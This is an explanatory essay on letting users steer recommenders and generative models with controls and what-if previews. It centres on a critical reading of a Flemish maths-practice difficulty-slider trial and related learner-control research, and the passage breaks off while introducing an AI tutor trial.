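# Letting users steer AI before it produces output: lessons from recommender controls and what-if explanations

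## How steering and what-if explanations work in a system that ranks

A recommender is software that scores the items in an existing catalogue for a particular user and shows the highest-scoring ones. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films, and some learning platforms to choose a pupil's next exercises. In many of these systems, users can only accept or ignore a suggestion. Researchers have therefore built recommenders that users can steer, which means changing a setting or a profile to change what the system produces next. Some of these also show users what a new setting would do before they commit to it.

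Generative models compose new text, images or actions instead of choosing from a catalogue. People steer them mostly by typing an instruction, checking the result and trying again, so a preview of an instruction's effect would be useful for these models too. Whether such a preview is possible depends on what makes previews work in a recommender, which is easiest to see in how a ranked list is calculated.

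### Scoring a catalogue

*Interacting with Recommenders* (Jugovac and Jannach) gives the usual definition of a recommender's task, which is to find a function that scores how relevant each item is to each user. The system then filters and ranks the items by that score. The function draws on a user model, which is what the system records or infers about the person (in education, a learner model). *Interactive recommender systems* (He, Parra and Verbert, 2016) describes the two main families of methods. In collaborative filtering, a film recommender might store each user as a list of ratings, find other people with similar ratings and suggest what those people liked. Content-based filtering compares descriptions of the items with a description of the user, without using data about other users. Hybrid systems combine the two.

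A toy example shows what steering does to such a score. Suppose a practice site holds three maths exercises. From a pupil's past answers the site works out two numbers between 0 and 1 for each exercise: *need*, which is how much practice the pupil still needs in that topic, and *challenge*, which is how far the exercise lies above the pupil's present level. One slider sets a value *s* between 0 and 1, and the site computes

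score = (1 − *s*) × need + *s* × challenge.

The slider thus sets both weights at once.

| Exercise | Need | Challenge | Score at *s* = 0.2 | Score at *s* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions drill | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Equation puzzle | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Geometry proof | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

When *s* is 0.2, the fractions drill comes first and the geometry proof last, and at 0.7 the order is reversed. Moving from 0.2 to 0.3 changes all three scores but not their order, because the puzzle overtakes the drill only once *s* passes one third. A pupil who sees only the list could reasonably conclude that the slider is broken. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023), which concerns a maths platform in Flemish schools, cites earlier evidence that people value control over recommendations but can also suspect that the control is an illusion.

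While the pupil drags the slider, the site can redo the six multiplications and redraw the list. The same formula produces the final list, so this preview will match it as long as the catalogue and the learner model don't change.

Some real recommenders expose their weights. One example, cited by He and colleagues, is TasteWeights, which lets users fine-tune the weights on different parameters. But many modern recommenders rely on matrix factorisation or neural networks. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, observe that the numbers inside such models have no obvious meaning, which makes it very hard to explain how a particular list came about. A preview is easier to provide for these models than an account of reasons, because the system can run again with the new setting and display the new list even if nobody can interpret the steps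 in between.

### Where the user can intervene

The slider in the example changes the formula, but the pupil could also change its input or output. In *Investigating the Effects of Different Levels of User Control*, Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) distinguish between control over the input, the process and the output.

Input control means editing the user model. Earlier systems let people add, delete or re-rate the items in their profile, or adjust a picture of their interests. Suppose the pupil tells the practice site that fractions are no longer a problem, and the need value for the drill falls from 0.9 to 0.3. At *s* = 0.2, the drill's score then drops to 0.28 and it moves from first place to last. Process control means choosing the algorithm or changing its parameters, as the pupil does with the slider. Output control means sorting the finished list, removing items from it or rating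 them. A pupil who deletes the drill from the list removes it for now, but unless the site treats the deletion as feedback, the scores stay the same and the drill can return tomorrow.

Most of the interactive recommenders that Ain and colleagues reviewed let users control the input, and fewer let them control the process. The review lists only four that let users control the input, the process and the output.

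Input control can also be slow to show its effect, which matters for previews. Jannach and colleagues note that systems typically do not use a new rating immediately, so a user may see no change after giving one and may not even know that ratings influence the list. Preference forms, where the user ticks favourite genres or topics, usually work better for this because the system can update its recommendations immediately.

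### Four questions a user might ask

Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied explanations in context-aware applications, which act on circumstances such as a user's location or activity. They found that people ask other questions about these applications besides "why did it do that?", and that the type of explanation affects what people understand. Four types of explanation from this line of work apply directly to the practice site with its slider at 0.2.

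A *why* explanation gives the reasons for a result. For example, the fractions drill is first because the pupil needs the practice and need carries 80% of the weight. A *why-not* explanation gives the reasons the user didn't get an expected result. The geometry proof ranks below the drill because its high challenge value carries a weight of only 0.2. A *what-if* explanation shows what would happen under a different input or setting, such as how the list would look with the slider at 0.7. A *how-to* explanation shows which setting would produce the result the user wants, such as moving the slider past 0.625 to put the geometry proof first. A counterfactual explanation is similar to a how-to explanation. It describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different result, and researchers have a formula for it.

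Why and why-not explanations account for a result that already exists. A preview is a what-if explanation shown before the decision, so it pairs naturally with a control. In *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*, Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues (2025) say that controlling a model can teach people how it behaves, and that seeing how it reaches its results can make them want to correct it.

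### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rather than scoring items in a catalogue. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. Suppose someone asks for a retirement toast, and the model gives "Friends" a probability of 0.5 as the opening word, "Tonight" 0.3 and "Taylor" 0.2. If the procedure draws "Tonight", the model computes all later probabilities for a toast that begins with that word.

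The same prompt can therefore give different outputs, and the differences build up with each token. With only two equally likely tokens at each of a hundred steps, there would be 2<sup>100</sup> possible texts, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. Developers can reduce the randomness, and if the program always takes the most probable token, repeated runs of one prompt come out nearly the same. But *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) points out that slight changes in wording can lead to significantly different outputs, so a user who edits one phrase cannot infer the next result from the last one. The paper is about the chatbots of 2023, and newer models may well tolerate rewording better, but they still sample their tokens.

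### The gulfs between a person and a system

Designers had terms for these difficulties long before language models. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, starts by observing that people have goals in their own terms, while a machine has physical controls and states. The *gulf of execution* is the distance from the person's goal to the actions the machine accepts. The *gulf of evaluation* is the distance from the machine's state to the person's understanding of whether the goal has been met.

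Norman's refrigerator had two compartments and two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food". The labels suggested one control per compartment, but the controls interacted, probably because the refrigerator had a single cooling mechanism and a single thermostat. The instructions told the owner to allow 24 hours for the temperature to settle, by which time it was hard to remember what they had changed. Bath taps are a milder case. The bather cares about temperature and total flow, but the taps control hot and cold water, so making the bath hotter at the same flow means adjusting both taps. The single-lever tap solved this by using one direction of movement for temperature and another for flow.

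Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, discuss a style of interface that narrows both gulfs, in which people make quick, reversible changes and see the effect immediately. A slider with a live list fits that description. They also warn that a checklist of surface features is unlikely to capture what makes these interfaces good. The refrigerator example supports this, since two clearly labelled dials would pass most checklists.

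Subramonyam and colleagues argue that the older account is incomplete for language models. Plain language narrows the gulf of execution, because a person can state a goal directly. But in conventional software the designer has already worked out what people might intend and built a button for it, while a user facing an empty text box has to work that out themselves. The researchers use the term *gulf of envisioning* for the distance between a first intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it, and they divide it into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to frame the task so that the model can accomplish it, the instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request, and the intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the output or whether it is any good.

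The paper's running example is the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". The model will produce a toast even if the user has not thought about the occasion, the length, the tone or Taylor's love of golf. That user has little to compare the first draft with, and may settle on it and polish it when a quite different speech would have been better. The gulf of envisioning is a theory built from cognitive psychology and an analysis of existing interfaces, so it identifies where users are likely to struggle but does not measure how often they do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as a core design problem, and argues for work on both the interfaces and the models' understanding of their users.

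A pupil using a slider avoids most of this, because someone has already decided that the relevant choice is between practising weak topics and trying something harder. The pupil only has to pick a point between the two.

### Five conditions for a useful preview

The preview on the practice site works because five things hold at once:

1. The controls are few and understandable.
2. The system can compute the effect and show it before the user commits.
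3. The same setting gives the same kind of result again.
4. A control changes what it names and little else.
5. The user can judge the result.

The first condition can fail even in recommenders. Jannach and colleagues judge that control over the algorithm gives users the most power in principle but also carries the highest risk of overwhelming them. They cite an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommender, in which users could switch between four algorithms and saw the list change at once, but got no explanation of how the algorithms worked. A prompt box has as many possible settings as there are things a person could type, although it looks simpler because it is a single control.

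Showing users the effect of a choice before they commit to it matters partly because people are afraid of committing. Jannach and colleagues report a survey about an Amazon feature that let customers exclude a past purchase from their recommendations. About 75% of participants found the feature's meaning very clear or could guess it, yet only about 8% had used it. Asked why they would not use it, around a quarter of a second group mentioned bad consequences, such as irreversible changes to their profile. A preview or an undo button would address that fear, but it would not help the third of that group who had no interest in recommendations. Previews face a different obstacle in language models, because the surest way to find out what a prompt will produce is to run it, so a faithful preview of a long text takes about as much computation as generating the text.

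Sampling puts the third condition in doubt, because a trial output is only one of very many the system could produce. The condition requires only the same kind of result, so two toasts with different jokes can meet it if both are short and warm. But a user cannot tell from one toast which of its features will recur. *GUIDE* (2026), a tool for people who design generated interfaces, addresses this by generating repeatedly, so that the designer sees a range of outputs before deciding what to change.

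Norman's refrigerator fails the fourth condition, and the toy slider barely meets it. The slider's two weights add up to 1, so more challenge always means less practice on weak topics. That is acceptable if the labels at the two ends name both, but misleading if the only label is "challenge". A designer has no such formula to check for side effects (changes in properties that the user did not ask to change) in generated text, where length, tone, vocabulary and content all come from the same sequence of tokens.

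A display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment by Gedikli and colleagues, summarised by Jannach and colleagues, 105 participants rated films after seeing only an explanation of the recommendation. They then unknowingly rated the same films again, this time with full details and a trailer. Explanations that counted how many other users had rated the film highly led to the largest overestimates. Clouds of keywords about the film's content took longer to read, but they produced first ratings very close to the informed ones. Participants could use the trailer to correct their first impressions. A person reading a generated report on an unfamiliar subject may have nothing comparable, and a preview of that report would be just as hard to judge.

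## A difficulty slider in Flemish schools: the 2023 trial

Wiski, a real counterpart to the toy practice site, is a website where secondary-school pupils in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, answer multiple-choice maths questions. Jeroen Ooge, Leen Dereu and Katrien Verbert, researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven, extended it to recommend exercises, let pupils steer the difficulty with a slider and show them a chart of the slider's impact. Their randomised trial, reported in *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, tested whether the slider and the chart made pupils trust the platform more. The slider alone made no significant difference, but pupils who also saw the chart reported more trust.

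Ooge and colleagues later cited this result as showing that communicating the impact of control is essential for trust, and they designed a slider with a real preview partly for that reason. The trial offers only limited support for that claim and the design, because each pupil solved just six exercises.

### How Wiski rated pupils and exercises

Wiski used the Elo rating system, which Arpad Elo devised for ranking chess players. The gap between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning. After a game, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, with larger changes when the result was unexpected. On a learning platform, the pupil plays against the exercise, and a right answer counts as a win for the pupil. Vermeiren, Hofman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Balancing stability and flexibility* that educational platforms often prefer Elo because it is simple,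 needs little computation and updates after every answer, although it is less precise than some models that need more computation.

If *L* is the learner's rating and *E* the exercise's, Wiski predicted the chance of a right answer as

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E* − *L*)/400</sup>).

Equal ratings give a chance of one half. After the answer, Wiski updated both ratings:

new *L* = *L* + *k* × (*X* − *P*)

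new *E* = *E* − *k* × (*X* − *P*)

Here *X* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *k* sets how much a single answer counts. The researchers set *k* to 160.

Pupils set their own starting rating by placing themselves on a scale with five marked levels, from novice to expert, and Wiski converted their position to a number between 1000 and 2000. Teachers set the starting ratings of the exercises by estimating their difficulty on the same levels. When a pupil chose a topic, Wiski picked the two exercises whose predicted chance of a right answer was closest to 0.7, a value the researchers took from earlier work as reasonably challenging.

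For a pupil rated 1500, the formula gives a 0.7 chance of a right answer on an exercise rated 147 points lower, so Wiski looks for one near 1353. A right answer adds 160 × 0.3 = 48 points and brings the pupil to 1548. A wrong answer removes 160 × 0.7 = 112 points and leaves the pupil at 1388. The changes balance out for a pupil who gets seven in ten of these exercises right, because seven gains of 48 points equal three losses of 112.

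According to Vermeiren and colleagues, a large fixed *k* lets ratings follow changes in ability quickly but makes them volatile, while a small *k* gives steadier ratings that take longer to reach the right level. A slow system would have been of little use in a trial with six exercises per pupil. With the trial's large *k*, however, one lucky guess on a multiple-choice question leaves a pupil 160 points higher than a wrong answer would have.

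### What the slider changed

After each series of two exercises, pupils with the slider could ask for easier or harder ones. The slider had 20 steps, and it worked by lowering or raising the pupil's own rating by up to 10%. If the pupil at 1548 pushes it all the way to "harder", the rating becomes about 1703. (That is the result after a single right answer. A pupil who got both exercises in the series right would already be at about 1587 before touching the slider.)

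Here, a full push towards "harder" raises the difficulty Wiski aims for from 1401 to 1556. That 155-point increase is more than three right answers would add. If 1548 was an accurate estimate of the pupil's level, the chance of a right answer falls from 70% to about 49%. A full push towards "easier" would instead raise it to about 85%.

This is input control, because the pupil edits the learner model, whereas the slider on the toy site changed the weights in the formula. As a result, Wiski used one number for both the pupil's maths ability and the difficulty the pupil wanted. A pupil who wanted harder exercises for one series was recorded as a stronger pupil until enough wrong answers corrected the rating. The slider therefore doesn't meet the condition that a control should change what it names and little else. The researchers point out that if ratings had consequences, pupils could exploit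 this by lowering their level to get more answers right or raising it to impress an inattentive teacher. In the later design, the slider changes a difficulty setting without changing the mastery level.

The slider was otherwise a simple control. Eleven adolescents tried early versions while thinking aloud, and the researchers dropped a second slider, for the ratings of the exercises, after it confused some of them. The same position always changed a given rating by the same amount. But the change was a percentage, so a position that moved a rating of 2000 by 200 points moved a rating of 1000 by only 100. One pupil in the trial wanted to go up one of the five levels but went up two.

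### Three groups of pupils

The researchers contacted 30 teachers, and four agreed to take part with their classes. All 76 pupils they invited, aged 12 to 17, joined the study. Five did not complete the questionnaire, which left 71 for the analysis. Of these, 22 had been randomly assigned to a group without the slider, 25 to a group with it and 24 to a group with both the slider and the chart.

The chart appeared after the pupil had used the slider. Its line showed how the pupil's mastery level had changed, and a short text described how much of the change came from the exercises and how much from the slider. Apart from the chart and the slider, the groups had nearly the same experience. Everyone set a starting level, read a general explanation of how Wiski chose exercises, picked a topic and solved three series of two exercises. The two slider groups also saw another introductory screen.

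The pupils then rated 31 statements on 7-point scales. The researchers measured trust in two ways. One was the rating of a single statement, "I trust Wiski to recommend me maths exercises". The other, which they call multidimensional trust, was the average of three scores: trusting beliefs (whether Wiski seemed competent, benevolent and honest), intention to return, and perceived transparency (how well pupils felt they understood why they got their exercises).

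### Trust with and without the chart

The table gives the differences between the groups' average scores. The *p*-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the added features had no effect, and the researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant.

| Measure | Slider compared with no control | Slider and chart compared with no control | Slider and chart compared with slider |
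|---|---|---|---|
| Single-question trust | 0.00 (0.504) | +0.78 (0.017) | +0.78 (0.020) |
| Multidimensional trust | +0.15 (0.207) | +0.55 (0.009) | +0.40 (0.039) |
| Perceived transparency | +0.29 (0.068) | +1.04 (below 0.001) | +0.74 (0.002) |
| Perceived benevolence | +0.16 (0.263) | +0.61 (0.011) | +0.45 (0.035) |
| Ease of revising preferences | +0.33 (0.080) | +0.43 (0.030) | +0.10 (0.325) |

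The slider alone did not significantly change trust or perceived transparency. The slider and chart together raised both measures of trust, and perceived transparency was one point higher than in the group without control. Perceived competence, honesty and intention to return did not differ significantly between the groups.

The last column matters most for judging the chart, because those two groups differed only in whether they saw it. The evidence there is weaker than "significant" suggests. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can only detect higher scores in the group with more features. Two-sided tests, which also allow for a feature lowering trust, would roughly double each *p*-value. Single-question trust would still be significant, at about 0.04, but multidimensional trust would not, at about 0.08. Comparing three pairs of groups on each measure also makes a significant result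 more likely to occur by chance. With two-sided tests and a threshold divided by three to allow for this, only the two increases in transparency with the chart remain significant. The researchers limited the number of comparisons by first running an overall test across the three groups, but they acknowledge that false positives could remain.

Transparency also accounts for much of the rise in multidimensional trust. It makes up a third of that score, so its 1.04-point increase contributed about 0.35 of the 0.55-point rise. Someone who defines trust as willingness to rely on the platform might not count transparency at all. The single question about trust avoids this problem and shows the larger increase, but one question is a crude measure of something so complicated.

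The small groups also make it hard to conclude that the slider had no effect. With 22 pupils in one group and 25 in the other, a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a change to an interface. The trial could have missed a modest effect on trust. The slider could also have reduced trust slightly, which a one-sided test would not have detected.

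### More trust without more perceived control

The questionnaire included four statements about perceived control, or how much influence pupils thought they had. One asked whether they felt able to tell Wiski what they wanted. Scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, so pupils with a slider felt no more in control than pupils without one. The questionnaire therefore doesn't support the natural explanation that pupils trusted the platform more because the chart showed them that the slider worked and made them feel more in control.

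The researchers suspect that the four statements about control did not measure it well. The statements were broad, pupils' answers were polarised, and the resulting score had almost no correlation with anything else in the questionnaire, including two other sets of questions about control. Pupils' comments show that they knew about the slider, and the logs show that they often used it. The comparison group also had some control, since its members had set their own starting level and chosen a topic, and most had no reason to know that a slider existed.

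Poor questions may not be the only explanation. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research that extra control features may not make learners feel more in control if they are unsure how to use them. One pupil with the slider was unsure whether Wiski had understood the request for slightly harder exercises. But if such uncertainty were the main reason, the chart should have helped, and the group with the chart felt no more in control either. The chart added only 0.10 points to the slider's effect even on the narrower question of how easily pupils could revise their preferences.

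Pupils' comments suggest that the slider changed what they thought about. Pupils without it mostly said they trusted Wiski because of its professional design or its usefulness for practice. Those with the slider referred about twice as often to whether the exercises suited their level, and some questioned whether an algorithm could judge this as well as a teacher. Such reflection need not increase trust, since a pupil who realises that an algorithm is estimating their ability from a handful of answers has good reason to be cautious.

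### How pupils used the slider

Most pupils who moved the slider did so sensibly. They often raised their level after a series that had gone well. After a bad one, they usually left it alone or lowered it, and rarely raised it.

Average ratings rose in all three groups, by 58 points without the slider, 101 with it and 135 with the slider and the chart. Part of the increase in the two slider groups came directly from pupils moving the slider towards "harder". Excluding those moves, the two groups gained 60 and 98 points, which was not significantly more than the 58 points in the group without the slider (*p* = 0.132).

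The researchers suggest that the slider helped pupils reach a suitable difficulty sooner. That is plausible, since a full push has the same effect as three right answers, but the trial had no separate measure of pupils' ability to confirm it. The ratings are not good evidence of learning either. A correctly rated pupil's rating should on average stay the same, so a general rise means that pupils did better than their ratings predicted. They may have improved, or they may have placed themselves too low at the start.

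A larger Dutch study, *Self-adapting the success rate when practicing math* (2016), did test learning. Its 192 primary-school children took a test before and after maths training, during which some could choose how high a success rate they wanted. They seemed to appreciate having the choice, but it did not measurably improve their motivation to practise, their maths skills or their belief in their own ability. The Flemish pupils who commented on their slider all liked it too, but popularity alone does not show that a control is useful.

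### Impact or progress

The chart showed both what the slider had done and how the pupil was getting on, so the higher trust could have come from seeing one's progress alone. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a fourth group that saw a chart of its progress but had no slider.

Most series of exercises led to a higher rating, so pupils with the chart mostly saw a rising line, and the researchers suggest that this may be why they found Wiski more benevolent. Pupils in the other two groups saw a screenshot of the chart at the end, and all but one of those who commented said they would have liked to have it, mostly to see their current level and how it was developing. One thought it would be handy "to see how bad you are at maths". The group with the chart also gained more points from its answers alone, 98 compared with 60 in the group with only the slider. That difference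 may well be due to chance, but doing well could by itself make pupils think better of a platform.

The result might have been different if the line had mostly gone down. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (Borchers, Ooge and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with six American middle-school students about designs for a maths practice app that displayed their estimated mastery. Four often made choices to avoid lowering their displayed level, and one expected never again to select a skill if the app predicted a drop. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the researchers who ran the Flemish trial had a similar worry. They advise against showing pupils their mastery level so often that repeated drops discourage them.

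Another useful comparison would have been a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no real information. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert had already recommended such baselines for studies of how much transparency people need. In the Flemish trial, a placebo chart could have shown whether pupils responded to the information or just to an extra, attractive screen.

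### Feedback after the choice

Pupils saw the chart only after they had set the slider, so it served as feedback rather than a preview. Wiski could easily have shown the effect earlier, as the toy site does, because calculating the new rating takes a single multiplication.

The timing limited what pupils could learn from the slider. They could use it three times, but the third time came after the last series of exercises, just before the questionnaire, so at most two of their choices affected exercises they solved during the trial. Several pupils said they could not judge the platform after so few exercises, and the researchers warn that trust can change quickly while people are still getting used to a system.

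The chart also showed the pupil's level rather than the exercises that would follow from it. Pupils can tell whether an exercise is too hard by trying it, an advantage this platform has over many others, but they can't check a mastery level that way. The line showed Wiski's estimate, including any points the pupil had just added with the slider, so a pupil who asked for harder exercises saw their level rise without having solved anything. Pupils had to read the accompanying text to see whether a change came from the slider or from their work on exercises.

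The trial also doesn't show whether the chart helped pupils understand the slider. The transparency score measures how well pupils felt they understood the recommendations. About half of the answers were negative for the most direct statement, that Wiski explains why it recommends its exercises. The researchers propose that future studies test understanding with tasks. For example, before letting go of the slider, pupils could predict how hard their next exercises will be.

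## A slider that shows its effect before practice begins

Wiski showed pupils the slider's effect only after they had moved it. Ooge and Verbert later worked with Arno Vanneste and Maxwell Szymanski to design a platform that shows pupils how a difficulty could affect their mastery level while they are still choosing. The team started with explanations of recommendations and added the slider only before the last of four small studies. The studies involved 28 people recruited through schools and educational technology companies in Flanders.

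### From explaining recommendations to steering them

The first prototype put a panel of explanations next to a recommended series of exercises. A "why" explanation showed that the exercises were close to the pupil's mastery level. A "what-if" explanation showed how the pupil's mastery of each topic would change if they solved the whole series correctly. Three teachers and six people from educational technology companies discussed the prototype for two hours. They wanted less information on the screen, and the teachers asked for explanations that would motivate pupils because, in their experience, pupils often give up. So the what-if explanation came out as the most valuable part.

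In the second prototype, each topic was a line of dots, one for each exercise, in order of difficulty. A label marked the pupil's level, and highlighted dots near it marked the recommended exercises. The what-if explanation used the same lines and showed the label moving along them. Six pupils from grades 8 to 11 tried this version while thinking aloud, and all of them found the dots confusing at first. One thought the dots were other pupils and concluded that the platform compared people with each other, as collaborative filtering does.

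Even so, five of the six understood that the recommendations depended on their own earlier results and mastery level. Few pupils wanted the why explanation, which was a bigger problem than pupils missing its message. Only one said that knowing the reasons made practising more appealing. Two said that seeing the progress they could make was motivating, and most asked for some say in which exercises they got.

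Seven teachers and pedagogical experts then discussed the same prototype in two focus groups. They doubted that pupils who have to do the exercises anyway need to know the reasons for a recommendation. A former teacher who now works in educational publishing said, "Students just want to know which exercises they should solve." The groups preferred to show pupils what they would gain from practising.

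They did think the why explanation could be useful for teachers. It could show teachers how the platform chooses exercises, which many find unfamiliar. It could also help them monitor pupils, spot problematic exercises and explain to parents why their child got a particular series. This difference makes sense because pupils mostly just do the recommended exercises, while teachers also have to justify them.

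The focus groups disagreed about control. In one group, a participant said that a pupil who had carelessly guessed five answers might be given too low a mastery level, and should be able to try something harder. The other group doubted that young pupils have enough self-direction to choose their own topics and exercises. A difficulty slider is a compromise, since the pupil can correct the level while the algorithm still picks the exercises.

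For the third prototype, the researchers dropped the why explanation and linked the what-if explanation to a slider. They had noticed pupils often skipped the text and did not connect the explanations with the exercises beside them. They suspected this was partly because the display was static, so they made it change as the pupil moved the slider.

Six grade 7 pupils tried several versions of the new screen, including one with only the slider and one that added the what-if explanation. All six understood the slider immediately, and it prompted five of them to give some thought to their own level. Five liked the version with the what-if explanation best. One pupil had believed that solving a series correctly always raises the mastery level by one step, and learned from the display that it doesn't.

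The link to the slider may have made pupils pay more attention, but the studies can't establish that. Between the two rounds of sessions, the researchers also removed the confusing dots, turned the scale upright and divided it into five coloured levels, and the pupils in the second round were younger. The researchers judged attention by watching the pupils, and all six still skipped or only glanced at the text above the slider.

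### What the slider sets and what the preview shows

The final design runs on a working platform with a real recommendation algorithm. A pupil chooses a topic and can read how the mastery levels work. The platform then compiles a series of three exercises that fits the pupil's level. Before starting, the pupil can use the slider to change a difficulty parameter in the algorithm, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very hard) in steps of 0.1. As the handle moves, the pupil sees either the what-if explanation or a motivational sentence. The pupil then solves the exercises and can start again with a new series.

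Unlike Wiski's slider, this one does not change the mastery level, so it affects little beyond what its label describes. It is also a single control, and pupils understood it immediately.

This preview is more limited than the one on the toy practice site, where the pupil saw the new list of exercises. Here the pupil sees only the mastery level they would reach by solving the whole series correctly, not the exercises or the chance of getting them all right. The preview predicts a consequence of the output that depends on the pupil as well as the platform. Even if the platform calculates the best case exactly, the pupil may still reach a different level.

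The motivational sentences give even less information about the setting. The researchers modelled them on "wise feedback", a technique in which a teacher sets high standards and expresses confidence that the learner can meet them. When the slider is below 0.6, every sentence encourages the pupil to consider harder exercises. Above 0.6, the sentences support the pupil's choice. The sentence shown depends on the slider's position, not on how the pupil did in the last series. One pupil who had wanted easier exercises chose slightly harder ones after reading such a sentence. Another objected that the platform should not promote harder exercises to someone who has just made mistakes.

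### What a best case leaves out

A best-case preview can make a difficult setting look better than it is. Suppose a platform used Wiski's formula, with *k* again at 160, but updated ratings only once, after a series of three equally difficult exercises. If the pupil's rating is accurate, the possible changes are as follows.

| Chance of solving each exercise | Change if all three are right | Chance of all three right | Change if all three are wrong | Average change |
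|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | +72 | 61% | −408 | 0 |
| 70% | +144 | 34% | −336 | 0 |
| 50% | +240 | 12.5% | −240 | 0 |

A pupil who sees only the best case would conclude that the hardest setting is more than three times as good as the easiest, without seeing that the chance of reaching that best case drops from 61% to one in eight. Showing the worst case as well would not correct this impression, because a pupil loses fewer points for failing a hard exercise than for failing an easy one.

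The average change is zero at every setting, so a preview of the average would stay the same as the pupil dragged the slider. Other methods of estimating mastery give different numbers, and some allow for what the pupil learns from each attempt. But the example shows that a pupil can't necessarily tell from a preview of the rating which difficulty is best for learning.

Ooge and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They suggest that the preview could also show the worst-case decline, or the change to expect based on similar learners' results. They worry that large promised gains will stop motivating pupils once pupils find they can't reach them.

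Borchers and colleagues had already shown all three cases to the six American pupils who discussed designs for a maths practice app. In those mock-ups, the worst case assumed that the pupil got every step of a problem wrong, the best case assumed every step right, and the usual case drew on the pupil's past performance. All six preferred the usual case, and one said it was the most helpful because it matched how they normally practised.

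The cases were harder to understand than a single prediction. Two pupils at first thought that "worst case" meant the topics they were worst at. Most pupils worked out the meaning by using the buttons, but one kept reading the three cases as a record of past results. The researchers note that pupils this age are still developing the ability to imagine alternative outcomes. The interviews, held in 2023, used mock-ups, so they do not show how pupils would use such a preview while practising.

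The display also influenced what pupils wanted to practise. When they saw only their current mastery, they tended to pick their weaknesses. With the what-if explanations, they were more drawn to skills they had almost mastered. Borchers and colleagues welcome this shift because early success can keep pupils practising. They also expected practice on such skills to lead to mastery sooner, but neither set of interviews could show whether it does.

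### Whether choosing helps people learn

For decades, researchers have studied learner control, which means letting learners make decisions about their own study. *Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology* (Karich, Burns and Maki, 2014) combined 18 studies of software that gave learners more or less control. The average benefit of more control was 0.05 standard deviations, which is practically zero. For maths it was −0.03, according to Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Ist Lernsoftware wirklich effektiver* (2017), a German review of the meta-analysis for teachers.

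This is only indirect evidence about a difficulty slider. Karich and colleagues counted software as learner-controlled if learners decided at least one thing, such as the pace, the order of the tasks or the number of exercises. A program that let pupils work at their own speed could therefore be grouped with one that let them choose a difficulty. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Review Casts Doubt on Importance of Learner Control in Computerized Instruction* that the studies appeared between 1996 and 2012 and that only eight of the 18 included school-age pupils.

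An average near zero could mean that control makes little difference to anyone, or that it helps some learners and harms others. Clearinghouse Unterricht criticises the meta-analysis for not testing how much the effects varied between studies. In one study it describes, Kopcha and Sullivan (2008) gave pupils in grades 5 and 6 a program about adding and subtracting integers, and let only some of them skip examples and exercises. Pupils who knew little beforehand learned most when they could not skip anything. Those who knew more were better at judging which version would suit them.

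Results from teaching without computers are similar. Hauk and Gröschner (2022), in *How effective is learner-controlled instruction under classroom conditions*, reviewed 20 studies from schools and universities. They had too few studies for a meta-analysis, so they reported the median effects of learner control, which were 0.04 standard deviations on learning and 0.18 on motivation.

Of the effects on learning, 11 were positive, none larger than 0.32 standard deviations, and eight were negative, most of them larger than 0.5. Several of those large negative effects are imprecise because they came from samples of 60 students or fewer. In two experiments with about 100 university students each, the effect also depended on the type of test. Students who had a choice did slightly better on multiple-choice questions about a text but worse on an essay.

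*AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* reports a trial with 125 university students, in which those who felt more in control tended to score higher on a test afterwards. Feeling in control may have helped them learn, or they may have felt more in control because they found the lecture easy to follow. The trial varied who or what gave the lecture, and did not let students choose a difficulty level.

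The classroom study closest to the slider is *Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners* (Kooi, Knoop-van Campen and colleagues, 2025). In four maths lessons, 98 Dutch pupils in grade 5 could switch between easy, medium and hard exercises, with predicted success rates of about 85%, 75% and 65%. A graph showed each pupil's ability score over time, with a background colour for the difficulty they had chosen. Some pupils never changed the setting, some mostly chose hard, some mostly chose easy, and others often switched between all three.

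The pupils knew more at the end of the week than at the start. But all of them could choose the difficulty, so the study cannot show whether they would have learned less if the platform had set it. Kooi and colleagues had to exclude one of the three topics because the platform's exercises had too little variety. Pupils who asked for easier exercises on that topic did not get them because there were none, which a preview of the exercises themselves would have made obvious.

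Earlier research also leaves open whether a platform should push pupils towards easier or harder exercises. Kooi and colleagues cite a study of secondary-school geography by Papoušek and Pelánek, in which pupils who chose easier tasks learned more slowly but were more motivated, while those who chose harder tasks learned faster with no loss of motivation. But in Jansen and colleagues' study of primary-school maths, where the software set the difficulty, pupils with easier tasks completed more of them and learned more. Sentences that always recommend harder exercises may therefore suit some pupils and subjects better than others.

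### When an algorithm chooses

There is better evidence that adapting the difficulty helps, at least when an algorithm does it. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and the same AI chatbot. For half of them, an algorithm chose each practice problem's difficulty from four levels, based on the student's attempts at solutions and conversations with the chatbot. The others got a fixed sequence from easy to hard within each module.

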